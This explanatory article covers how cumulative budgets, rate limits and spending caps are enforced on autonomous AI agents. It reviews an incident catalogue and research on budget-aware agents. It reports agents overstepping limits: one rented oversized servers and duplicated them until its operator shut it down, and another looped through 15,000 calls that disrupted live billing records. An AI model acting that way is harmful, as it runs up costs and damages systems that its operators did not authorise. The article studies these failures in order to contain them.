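# Enforcing cumulative budgets and rate limits on autonomous AI agents

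## What a cumulative limit is

A cumulative limit caps a total over many actions, such as the dollars an AI agent may spend in a day or the files it may delete in one run. Unlike an ordinary permission, which determines whether the agent may do something at all, it restricts how much the agent may do, counting what it has already done. Agents have run up bills that nobody intended even when they had permission for every step. Such limits existed long before AI agents, as disk quotas in operating systems and daily caps on bank cards. They have a new use with agents because an agent chooses its own actions and can take hundreds of them with no person watching.

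### The agent loop and what it costs

Here, an agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called the harness, runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.

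In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. This takes four passes through the loop and five tool calls. Larger jobs take dozens of calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it hands control back to the user. Without a limit, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

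Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long, or three quarters of an English word, by the rough estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, one of the strongest on sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Some tools cost extra, such as web search at $10 per thousand searches. Anthropic also gives an example bill of $0.705 for a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, an earlier model: $0.25 for 50,000 input tokens, $0.375 for 15,000 output tokens and $0.08 for an hour of running time.

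Longer runs can cost far more than this suggests, because the harness sends the whole history again with every call. Suppose a run on Fable 5.2 starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over 50 steps the model takes in 2.95 million tokens, at a cost of $23.60. Over 100 steps it takes in 10.9 million, at a cost of $87.20, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the price. Caching removes most of this increase, because providers charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt ($0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2). With the cache working at every step, the 100-step run would cost about $4 in input. A step limit is therefore a poor substitute for a spending limit.

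Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call. When the history approaches that size, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process, such as a spending limit the user typed in the first message.

### A limit on one action and a limit on a total

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds under two rules. No single refund may exceed $100, and all refunds together may not exceed $500 a day. One day, the agent issues five refunds of $100, and a sixth customer then asks for the same amount. The rule on single refunds allows it, but the system refuses because, added to the five earlier refunds, it would bring the day's total to $600.

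Payment cards already have cumulative limits. Under *Issuing spending controls*, a new card issued by the payments company Stripe has a default limit of $500 a day and a ceiling of $10,000 on any single purchase. The daily limit is the stricter of the two until the customer changes it.

In general there are several resources to limit at once. Write c_i(t) for the amount of resource i that the agent has used by time t, and B_i for the budget for that resource. The limit is then

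c_i(t) ≤ B_i for every resource i.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) states budgets for agents in this form, and *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the amount used as a running sum of what each step uses. To enforce the limit in advance, a system allows the next action, which would use x_i of resource i, only if c_i(t) + x_i ≤ B_i for every i. The sixth refund would bring the total to $600, which is over the $500 limit. The check requires knowing x_i beforehand, which is possible for a refund but not for a model's answer, whose length is uncertain until the model has finished writing it.

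The budgets are separate, so unspent dollars do not allow extra deletions, and exhausting any one budget stops the agent. The table lists the usual resources. The figures for tokens, money and calls are examples from Ye and Tan, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Resource | What counts against it | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text into and out of the model | 100,000 per task |
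| Money | Charges from outside services, purchases, refunds | $5.00 per task |
| Calls | Requests to a tool or service | 50 per task |
| Time | Seconds since the task began | One hour per task |
| Storage | Space in use at the moment | 10 gigabytes |
| Irreversible actions | Deletions, payments, messages sent | 20 deletions per session |

Unlike the other resources, storage can be recovered: deleting a file frees space, but used tokens and time are gone. Irreversible actions need their own count because their price is a poor measure of the harm they can do; deleting a customer database, for example, may cost a fraction of a cent.

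Lin and colleagues distinguish an agent's internal budget, which covers the tokens of its own reasoning, from its external budget, which covers what its actions commit in the world, such as money, time or warehouse space. The amounts used from each can differ greatly. On Fable 5.2, a model call with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs about two and a half cents and would barely count against a token budget, but its output might order a $5,000 transfer.

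### Windows, and soft and hard limits

A limit such as "$500 a day" needs a definition of a day. With a fixed window, the total returns to zero at a set time. Stripe's daily limits, for example, reset at midnight UTC. An agent could issue $500 of refunds at 23:55 and another $500 at 00:05, paying out $1,000 in ten minutes without breaking either day's limit.

A rolling window closes the gap by counting back from the moment of each check. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) uses one to total a team's payments over the past 24 hours. At 00:05 the refunds from 23:55 would still count, and the system would refuse further ones. An exact rolling window requires a longer record, because it needs the amount and time of every payment still inside it, whereas a fixed window needs only a running total and the time of the last reset.

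Some limits apply to a session, meaning one continuous run of an agent, rather than to a period of time. For example, the Agent SDK has an option to set a maximum budget in dollars. Total spending accumulates across messages in a conversation, and clearing the conversation resets it to zero.

Limits also differ in what happens at the threshold. A soft limit warns or advises but does not stop the agent. A hard limit blocks further actions, whatever the agent does. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a guide for customers who pay for its models by use, describes one of each. A spend alert sends a notification when the month's costs reach a chosen amount, but lets requests continue. Once costs reach a hard spend limit, requests fail with an error until the customer raises or removes the limit or the next monthly cycle begins. Recorded spending can still slightly exceed the limit, by an amount called the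 overshoot, because the block takes a moment to spread through OpenAI's systems.

Ye and Tan make the same distinction within a single agent's run. Their soft enforcement puts the remaining budget into the prompt and relies on the agent to keep within it. Their hard enforcement uses a monitor outside the agent, which adds up consumption after each action and halts the run when a budget is used up. Even a prompt that forbids the agent to spend more than $5 is a soft limit, because nothing halts the agent if it spends $6.

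### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how much may happen in a given period. A common way to enforce one is the token bucket, a method from computer networking. Its tokens work as permits, and calling them permits avoids confusion with the tokens of a language model.

For example, a bucket might hold up to 10 permits, start full and gain one permit every second. Each call uses one permit, and the service refuses calls when the bucket is empty. If an agent makes 12 calls at once, 10 succeed and 2 are refused. Three seconds later the bucket holds 3 permits, and the agent makes 2 more calls, leaving 1. After nine seconds without calls the bucket is full again, and it gains no more permits however long the agent stays idle. As the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains, a full bucket allows a burst no larger than its capacity.

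The most calls that can pass in t seconds follows directly. The bucket can give out what it held at the start, at most its capacity b, plus what flows in at the refill rate r:

calls in t seconds ≤ b + r × t.

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can spend but doesn't cap the total. In the first hour, the example bucket allows up to 10 + 3,600 = 3,610 calls, or $1,805 at $0.50 per call. In a full day, it allows up to 86,410 calls, or $43,205, without the agent exceeding its rate limit.

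Slowing the refill helps only partly. A bucket that holds $500 and refills at $500 a day still allows $1,000 in its first day, and the total keeps growing after that. The total stays at b only if the refill is set to zero, which makes the bucket a plain budget.

Anthropic applies both kinds of limit to its customers. The Start tier in Anthropic's *Rate limits* has a spend cap of $500 per calendar month, and a token bucket enforces separate limits on requests and tokens per minute. For Claude Opus 5.5, the token limits are 2 million uncached input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a customer running at the full rate would spend $16 a minute and reach the monthly cap in about 31 minutes.

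### Why a limit needs a memory, and where to keep it

A program that decides from the request alone must give the same answer to identical requests. The first and sixth refunds can be identical in everything the rules mention, but the daily limit requires the system to allow the first and refuse the sixth. The decision therefore has to use some record of the past. This is true of every limit described so far that covers more than one action. Even the token bucket has to store its current level and the time of its last update.

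The usual terms for the difference are stateless and stateful. A stateless policy depends only on what comes with the request, such as who is acting, on what and for how much. A stateful policy also depends on facts that change as actions take place. In Peng and Wu's bank transfer example, the stateless rule denies any transfer above 10 credits. The stateful rule denies any transfer that would bring the team's total spending for the past 24 hours above the team's limit.

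A cumulative limit is a stateful policy that depends on an agent's history only through a sum. Other stateful policies use the history differently. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one under which an agent may send an email only after it has read the inbox, so the same request fails at first and succeeds later. An agent's history can therefore grant a permission as well as remove one.

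The memory can be kept in four places, and each has led to a view about where limits on agents belong. These views are compatible, and Ye and Tan's design draws on two of them.

On one view, the agent should hold the memory of past use and plan around its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a module that adds a short note to the agent's context at each step, showing how much of each tool's budget is used and how much is left. The agent then decides how to use this information.

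Another view is that the memory belongs in the infrastructure around the agent. A meter there records what the agent has used, and the harness, the provider or a gateway (a server between the agent and the services it calls) refuses further actions when the total reaches the limit. The Agent SDK's budget option works in the harness and OpenAI's hard spend limit works at the provider, so neither depends on the agent's own count.

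The limit can also be attached to the credential, such as the key or card that the agent presents to act. Stripe attaches limits to the card and carries them over to any card that replaces it. A program holding that card can spend up to its limits, regardless of what other software runs around the program. In this case, the card's issuer tracks the total spent.

The fourth view puts the memory in a policy engine, a program that records the agent's actions and checks each new one against written rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) keeps a journal of earlier events. Its rules can require that something happened at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since some event. Each test can be limited to a time window. Because the journal holds events and not only a total, the rules can depend on which actions the agent took and in what order.

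## How agents have overrun their budgets

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 public reports about agents and their budgets from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code and users file complaints and requests, known as issues. Khan counts 63 of the reports as confirmed incidents, in which a user complained of spending more than intended. The other 47 are supporting entries: 28 in which a maintainer (someone who helps run the project) acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases.

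The reports date from 2023 to April 2026 and concern 21 projects, most of them frameworks (ready-made code for building agents). LangChain and its sister projects account for 33 entries, Mastra for 17, and AutoGen and CrewAI for 11 each. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Khan also built a software library to prevent overruns and tested it against other tools, so the catalogue also serves as an argument for that library.

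### How Khan found and sorted the reports

Khan started from GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, which work like bookmarks. Each project also had to offer a budget or cost setting, or have an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". A wide search returned about 950 issues. A language model filtered these for relevance to cost, and Khan kept 76. A narrower manual search added 33, and a few more came later. Each issue had to include a stated loss or jump in token use, a description of what went wrong, or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Khan dates the two searches to summer and autumn 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 entries from 2026.

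Sorting the reports takes judgement, so a second person, Zahid Hussain, labelled them without seeing Khan's labels. There were four: a bug that the project had fixed, a bug that it had not fixed, a maintainer's statement about the problem, and a feature request. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 labels. (The sample is slightly larger than the catalogue because it includes three ratings from before Khan renumbered some entries.)

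Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each label. With p_o at 0.894 and p_e at about 0.35, kappa is 0.837. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

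This is a good result for the four labels, but it does not confirm the count of 63 incidents, which Khan reached through a separate grouping that the second rater did not score. The catalogue contains 82 bugs by the four labels, 27 fixed and 55 unfixed. Khan warns that the line between an unfixed bug and a feature request is the weakest in the scheme, since an issue asking how to control some cost could be either.

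The raters agreed much less about what had caused each overrun. Khan sorted the 110 entries into eight mechanisms, and kappa for these was only 0.44. The raters often disagreed when an entry fitted more than one mechanism. In one case, a user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the setting, so the entry could count as a retry loop or as a dropped setting. Only the labels for poor cost visibility (0.78) and media (0.65) were fairly reliable. Khan contradicts these figures in a later passage, which states that nobody measured agreement on the mechanisms.

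### Eight ways to overspend

The counts below cover all 110 entries, including the supporting ones.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | The agent or its harness repeats a failing step | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | Usage figures are missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | Each model call carries more text than the last | 13 | 7 |
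| Storage | Saved data multiplies | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | The framework has no working spending cap | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out | Several sub-agents overspend a shared budget | 11 | 6 |
| Dropped settings | The software accepts a setting and ignores it | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | Media files take up far more tokens than expected | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops and fan-out both multiply the number of calls. Each retry may cost only a few cents, but nothing in the loop tracks the total. One loop in the catalogue, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, started when the harness compacted the history. It cost one user $235 in four days. Another report of the same fault refers to at least ten more like it.

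In a fan-out, an agent passes parts of a task to several sub-agents that share a budget. If they all check the balance before any of them has recorded its spending, they all find enough money and go ahead. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents, which together overspent in all 30 trials.

The cost of each step rises as context, storage and media grow, so limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the total cost. In Mastra, a component that monitors an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. A call of that size would cost $16 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens. In DSPy, a library that tunes prompts automatically, the tuning step put training data into the prompts and overshot by 70%.

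Storage can grow in the same way. Suppose a harness saves the full history at every step. The 100-step run priced earlier would end with a history of 208,000 tokens, but the saved copies would total 10.9 million tokens.

Images use many tokens when software sends them as text. A common encoding called base64 turns a one-megabyte picture into about 1.33 million characters, or more than 300,000 tokens at four characters each. In one of Khan's entries, a single image encoded this way overflowed the model's context window 31 times over.

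The other three mechanisms are faults in how usage is measured or limited. Four reports about the framework Pydantic AI describe missing or wrong usage figures, and a cap that relies on such figures will act too late. Other frameworks had no spending cap, so their users relied on a limit on steps. In a case from LangGraph, one of the LangChain projects, an agent kept retrying after an error with only a step limit to stop it. Pydantic AI also had a bug that silently dropped the setting for turning off a model's extended reasoning, so a user would keep paying for reasoning tokens after switching them off.

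Khan counts 40 of the 110 entries as involving a faulty or missing meter or limit, 38 as involving repeated calls and 32 as involving growing calls. The boundaries between these categories are too vague for the differences in count to mean much. Still, a large part of the catalogue concerns budget controls that failed or did not exist, rather than agents that behaved strangely.

Khan argues that a working dollar cap would contain the damage from all eight mechanisms. This seems right, but the cap depends on accurate cost tracking, and poor cost visibility is the second most common entry in the table.

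### Recurrence, not frequency

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across many separately developed projects. It can't be used to estimate how often they happen, because Khan chose the projects partly for their reports of overspending and then searched them for more. There is also no count of the agent runs that stayed within budget, so the 63 incidents could have come from a hundred thousand runs or from a billion.

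For the same reason, retry loops are not necessarily more than twice as likely as fan-out in a given system, although the catalogue has 27 entries for retry loops and 11 for fan-out. Far fewer people may use sub-agents, or users may find a loop easier to recognise and report. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but agent use also grew, and Khan draws no trend from these figures. The catalogue also leaves out closed products, such as the coding tool Cursor, and incidents that companies did not disclose.

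Khan tried to reduce the selection problem by examining 20 other projects, chosen by their number of stars under the search term "LLM agent" and not by any mention of budgets. Khan pulled 3,461 issues from these projects and read 186 in full. Khan found 63 qualifying entries in 12 of the projects (the match with the 63 incidents is a coincidence). The four main mechanisms appeared again, along with a new one related to rate limits.

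This is decent evidence that the catalogue is not just a product of its search terms, though it is weaker than the main study. Khan did all the labelling alone, and only about 25 of the 63 entries rest on a reading of the full discussion. In addition, 60% of these projects had such reports, but that is not a failure rate, because a popular project with thousands of issues may need only one such report to be counted.

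Khan also notes that projects often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but no entry describes an overrun prevented before a user had paid for it. The speed of the fixes is more informative than the absence of prevented overruns, because people rarely file a complaint about money they did not lose.

### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help joining. It said it was an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire. About a day later the operator shut the agent down after it had run up a bill of $6,531.30.

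Lan Tian (2026), who watched the episode from inside the network, gives the first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, notes that outsiders can't freely check the agent's first message or the email about the bill. The story, including the size of the bill, therefore depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements.

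The details of the spending come from a secondhand account, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator, so these details deserve some caution. Cross reports that the agent rented five servers, each with 48 processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the setup ran into errors, the agent kept rerunning the same template, and each attempt added duplicate servers. Most of the bill came from these repeats. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

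A limit on the agent's model tokens would have done little, because the money went to AWS. A rule against renting large servers would have blocked the plan at the first request, without tracking past actions. If the operator had wanted servers of that size, a limit of five running at once would have allowed the first set and blocked the duplicates.

A spending cap would have taken effect later. The bill averaged about $272 an hour over the day, so a $100 cap would have been reached after about 22 minutes and taken effect then if the meter kept up with the charges. The only limit mentioned in the story is the AWS key's expiry date. At the same hourly rate, a full week would have cost about $45,700.

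The agent stopped when its operator shut it down, so Cross overstates what happened in saying that it resisted shutdown. Members of DN42 tried to stop it by distracting it, but failed. Lan Tian also describes attempts to waste its outgoing AWS traffic and to trap it in a tarpit, a site designed to keep an automated reader busy. Strangers could reach the agent and add to its costs, but only the operator could turn it off.

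### The accounting agent

A much faster overrun happened at an unnamed financial company. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security arm, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Pogorelec (2026) also used it for the headline of a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Because the company is anonymous, Mandiant is the only source for the figures. The details here follow Churchill's retelling.

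The company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

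These figures imply an average of about $3.33 per call and at least 250 calls a minute, or some $830 a minute. At that pace, different limits would have led to very different bills:

| Limit | When it acts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after five failed attempts | Within seconds | $17 |
| Hard cap of $500 | After about 36 seconds | $500 |
| Alert at $500, with a person stopping the agent 15 minutes later | After about 16 minutes | $13,000 |
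| Rate limit of 10 calls a minute, with a burst of 10 | From the 11th call, but never stops the agent | $2,000 in the first hour |

The cost given for the hard cap assumes that the cap takes effect immediately; each minute of delay would add $830. Churchill concludes that the company needed a limit that halts the agent, because an alert would have arrived too late. The arithmetic mostly supports this, although a quick response to an alert would still have saved most of the money. The rate limit would have given people more time to notice the spending.

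None of the spending limits directly addresses the disrupted transactions, because a single wrong change to a billing record could do harm within the first $17. As Churchill also argues, an agent that could only propose changes for a person or a second check to apply could not have altered the live records, however long it looped.

### A slow leak

Some overruns are too slow for a rate limit to catch. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, a blogger called artlu describes asking a harness to take in one large text file. The model call never succeeded, so artlu found another way, but the harness kept retrying in the background for about a week, which cost a couple of hundred dollars.

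Artlu's setup already had a limit, a daily allowance of credits, but it switched to a pay-as-you-go service when the credits ran out. The retries used up each day's credits in about half an hour and then ran at artlu's expense for the other 23 and a half hours. The allowance was a hard limit on one account, but it did not limit the total because the setup could switch to a second account.

If the loss was $200 over seven days, it averaged about $1.20 an hour, which is less than many people spend on ordinary use. Any rate limit loose enough for normal work would have allowed it. A cap of $10 a day on the paid service would have stopped the retries each day, but they would have resumed after every reset, costing $70 over the week. Only a limit on the job, such as a maximum number of attempts, would have ended the retries on the first day without anyone having to notice the problem.

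### Companies that used up a year's budget

Agents can also run up large bills while doing what their users want. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, citing Laura Bratton of The Information, reports that ServiceNow and Uber were among the companies that had already used up their AI token budgets for the year. Cockroach Labs' *The Bill Arrives* (2026) quotes Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, as saying in April 2026 that he was "back to the drawing board".

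Axios attributes these overruns to the number of requests agents make, not to any fault. It says a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* similarly traces much of the recent concern about costs to agents that developers deliberately run in the cloud. A company that bases its annual budget on how many prompts its staff used to send could exhaust it early even if every agent works correctly.

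This makes the choice of limit harder than in the runaway cases. Halting the accounting agent at $500 would have stopped no useful work, but a hard stop on a whole company's account would also stop work that people wanted and would have paid for.

Limits on single tasks do not cap the company's total spending either. If 1,000 engineers each run 20 tasks a day with a limit of $5 per task, they could spend $100,000 a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

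## The case for agents that manage their own budgets

The best argument for letting agents manage their own budgets is that an agent can plan its remaining work to fit the budget, while an outside cutoff can only stop it. The agent's context contains information about what is left to do, along with the request, the files it has read and the attempts that failed. A meter records only what the agent has used, so a hard stop ends useful work as readily as wasted work.

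Suppose a coding agent has ten tool calls left, two bugs to fix and a report to write. If it can see how many calls remain, it can fix the easier bug, run only the relevant tests and use its last call to write down what is left to do. Without that count, it may use about the same budget reading files for both bugs, then be cut off with half-edited code and no report. Earlier in a run, the count can also help an agent decide whether to take a step that uses less of the budget, such as reading a search summary instead of opening the whole page.

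### Three ways to give an agent a budget

The simplest way to tell an agent its budget is to put a figure in the prompt. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a model has $10,000 to answer 500 questions and pays a fixed price for each web search. One version of the prompt states how many more searches the model can afford, which would be 60 if each search cost $100 and it had already made 40. Another gives the price and the number of searches so far, and the model has to calculate how many remain. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that also receives a list of tool prices at the start, so it can consider them when it plans.

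A figure given only once is out of date after the first purchase. A running tally solves this because the harness calculates the new balance and adds it to the context after each step. The third way is to train the model on tasks with budgets and give it a higher reward for finishing within them.

### The Budget Tracker

The Budget Tracker, the module from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, combines a tally for each tool with advice. The opening prompt explains how to behave at four levels of remaining budget. For web research, the advice is as follows:

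| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages opened per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5, varied | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore widely |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3, precise | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | One cheap search or page, only if essential | (same allowance) | Answer, or admit there is no answer |

The researchers added the tracker to ReAct, a standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. They tested three models from 2025 on three sets of research questions: BrowseComp (1,266 questions that require persistent browsing), BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions in Chinese) and HLE-Search (200 exam questions that require searching). Each tool had a budget of 100 uses. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. Several gains are close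 to the variation between runs, but their consistency suggests a small, real effect.

Without the tracker, a larger budget made very little difference. Doubling the budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp from 50 to 100 raised its average number of searches from 13.95 to 14.24 and its accuracy from 12.4% to 12.6%. The agent had used up the smaller budget on fewer than 1% of questions. It usually stopped early, either because it treated its answer as good enough or because it was stuck.

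With the tracker, the same model reached 12.8% accuracy on a budget of 10. It made 40% fewer searches than the plain agent with a budget of 100 and cost 6.8 cents a question instead of 9.9. A plain agent with a budget of 10 cost only 5.2 cents a question, but its accuracy was 10.3%. At the same limit, the tracker led the agent to use more of its allowance, which raised both accuracy and cost.

The coding results are the best evidence for this view. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Gemini 3 Flash had a limit of 50 tool calls per task. It solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, at almost the same cost (18.5 and 18.9 cents). Both versions averaged about 46 calls, so many runs must have reached the limit or come close. Agents with the tracker probably had a fix ready before the cutoff more often. The gain fell to 7 points with a looser limit of 70 calls,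 which fits this explanation.

The tracker also helped in simulated customer service for a shop. With a limit of 10 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the agent made fewer calls. But none of these experiments separates the effect of the tally from the effect of the advice. An instruction to start with broad searches, for example, might help even an agent that has no tally.

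### Planning around the tally

The same researchers built a fuller method called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling) on top of the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that can only confirm one. It then keeps a branching checklist of steps, including failed ones, and records the resources each step used.

When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against every condition in the question. If all the conditions hold, the answer passes. If a few remain unverified and enough budget is left, the agent continues on the same path. If the evidence contradicts the answer, or the budget is too small to continue, the agent switches to another approach. A short summary replaces the old history each time. BATS keeps making new attempts until a budget runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

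The table gives the percentage of correct answers for plain ReAct, ReAct with the tracker, and BATS, in that order. All three methods had a budget of 100 uses per tool.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 / 14.6 / 24.6 | 31.5 / 32.9 / 46.0 | 20.5 / 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 / 10.7 / 14.3 | 26.5 / 28.7 / 34.3 | 14.7 / 17.3 / 19.5 |
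| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 / 14.0 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 31.1 / 41.5 | 20.5 / 23.0 / 29.0 |

These are large gains, but BATS also spent far more, even though the agents in the table had equal allowances. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, it averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits per question and cost about $1.10, compared with about 10 cents for plain ReAct.

A fairer comparison is with repeated ReAct runs that use up the same budget, with the final answer chosen by majority vote. BATS was more accurate than these at every budget tested on 200 BrowseComp questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of BATS that stops at the first answer to pass its checks scored about 37% at $0.23 a question, while repeated runs cost more than $0.50 a question for a similar score. So BATS uses money better, but its default version is a poor choice for someone who sets a budget as a ceiling and hopes to stay well below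 it.

### A search that narrows as the budget shrinks

BATS relies on the model to respond sensibly to the tally. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness and moves part of the rationing into a formula. Its method, budget-aware value tree search, keeps a tree of partial attempts at a question. At each step it picks one attempt to extend, and the model proposes the next action.

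The same model, given a different prompt, then rates how much the action helped, as a change of −4 to +4 points on a ten-point scale. The harness converts this rating to a value V between 0.1 and 1. If an attempt's value hasn't risen, the harness prompts the model to try a different approach. If the value reaches 0.8, the harness prompts it to answer.

The budget affects which attempt the search extends next. Let r be the fraction of the budget left, taking whichever is lower of the fractions for tool calls and tokens. The probability of choosing attempt i is

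P(i) = V_i^(1/r) / Σ_j V_j^(1/r).

If two attempts have values of 0.6 and 0.3, a search with its full budget left uses an exponent of 1 and picks the better one two times in three. With half the budget left, the exponent is 2 and the probability rises to 80%. It is 94% with a quarter left and 99.9% with a tenth left. The search therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on its best attempt. If the model has not answered by the time its tool calls run out or its remaining tokens fall to 20% of the budget, the harness makes it answer from the most promising attempt.

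Li and colleagues compared this tree search with repeated runs and a majority vote, under the same limits on tool calls and tokens. They tested two fairly small open models on four sets of questions that require combining several facts. With five tool calls, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% correctly using the tree search and 19.4% using repeated runs. Repeated runs needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. Qwen3-30B answered 38.6% correctly using the tree search with five calls. Using repeated runs, it answered 28.9% correctly with five calls and only 29.3% with 20.

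Removing parts of the method showed where the gain came from. With ten calls, repeated runs of GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.8%, and a tree that extended attempts at random scored 21.5%. Adding the model's ratings to the tree raised the score to 30.9%, and adding the budget formula, which relies on those ratings, raised it to 38.8%. This supports the claim that good rationing depends on information about the task, though it also shows that an ordinary program can do some of the rationing.

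Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the search will very probably reach the value at which it answers. The proof assumes that some path improves at every step and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The required budget can also be enormous. With ten attempts to choose from, exponents up to 5 and a gain of one point per step, their formula requires almost 20 million steps for 95% certainty of reaching that value. The experiments are better evidence, but they involve short questions and one tool at a fixed price. Li and colleagues list long tasks and irreversible actions as future work.

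### Training a model to keep to a budget

Smaller models often manage a budget poorly when given only a running tally of it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) showed two Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every turn. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate by writing code. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model successfully completed only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model overspent in more than half of its runs.

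They then trained the models with various rewards. Under the simplest rule, the agent earns 1 if it completes the task within budget and 0 otherwise. A stricter rule gives −1 for any overspending, so failing within budget scores higher than succeeding over it. The stricter rule generally produced the best compliance, but the simplest rule led to more successes within budget, perhaps because the harsher penalty made models hesitant near the limit.

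Another rule cut off each training run at the budget. In this experiment, it did worse than the simple rule, which let the agent overrun and then withheld the reward. Lamb and colleagues point out that a run cut off at the limit provides no training on what the agent does beyond it.

The trained agents put more app requests into each step when steps were scarce, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. They also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training, though no reward produced perfect compliance.

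*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to manage a budget without a running count of what they had used. The models first practised with a count and prompts about how to use it, then with only the total budget. With a budget of five searches, a trained Qwen2.5 model answered 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets. The best rival trained to search scored 40.3%, and BATS, which involves no training, scored 22.7%. Since the rivals had also learned to search, the gap with BATS isn't all due to budgeting. But the gap does suggest that the gains BATS made with large models may not carry over to small ones.

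### Anthropic's task budgets

Budget awareness is also available commercially through Anthropic's task budgets, which launched as a public beta in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a token budget for everything the model does in response to one user message, which may take many requests. Anthropic's servers then insert a countdown into the conversation and update it as the model works.

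The countdown includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results of those calls and its final text. In Anthropic's example, a model has 100,000 tokens to check code for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first tool call, which leaves 95,000. It then reads a 2,800-token result and writes another 4,000 tokens, leaving 88,200. It reads 1,200 more and writes a 6,000-token report, leaving 81,000. Each piece of the history counts only once, however often the harness resends it.

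The countdown therefore measures new work rather than cost. The 100-step run priced earlier would use about 200,000 tokens of a task budget, but its model calls would process 10.9 million input tokens. The countdown also weights all tokens equally, even though output on Claude Fable 5.2 costs five times as much as uncached input.

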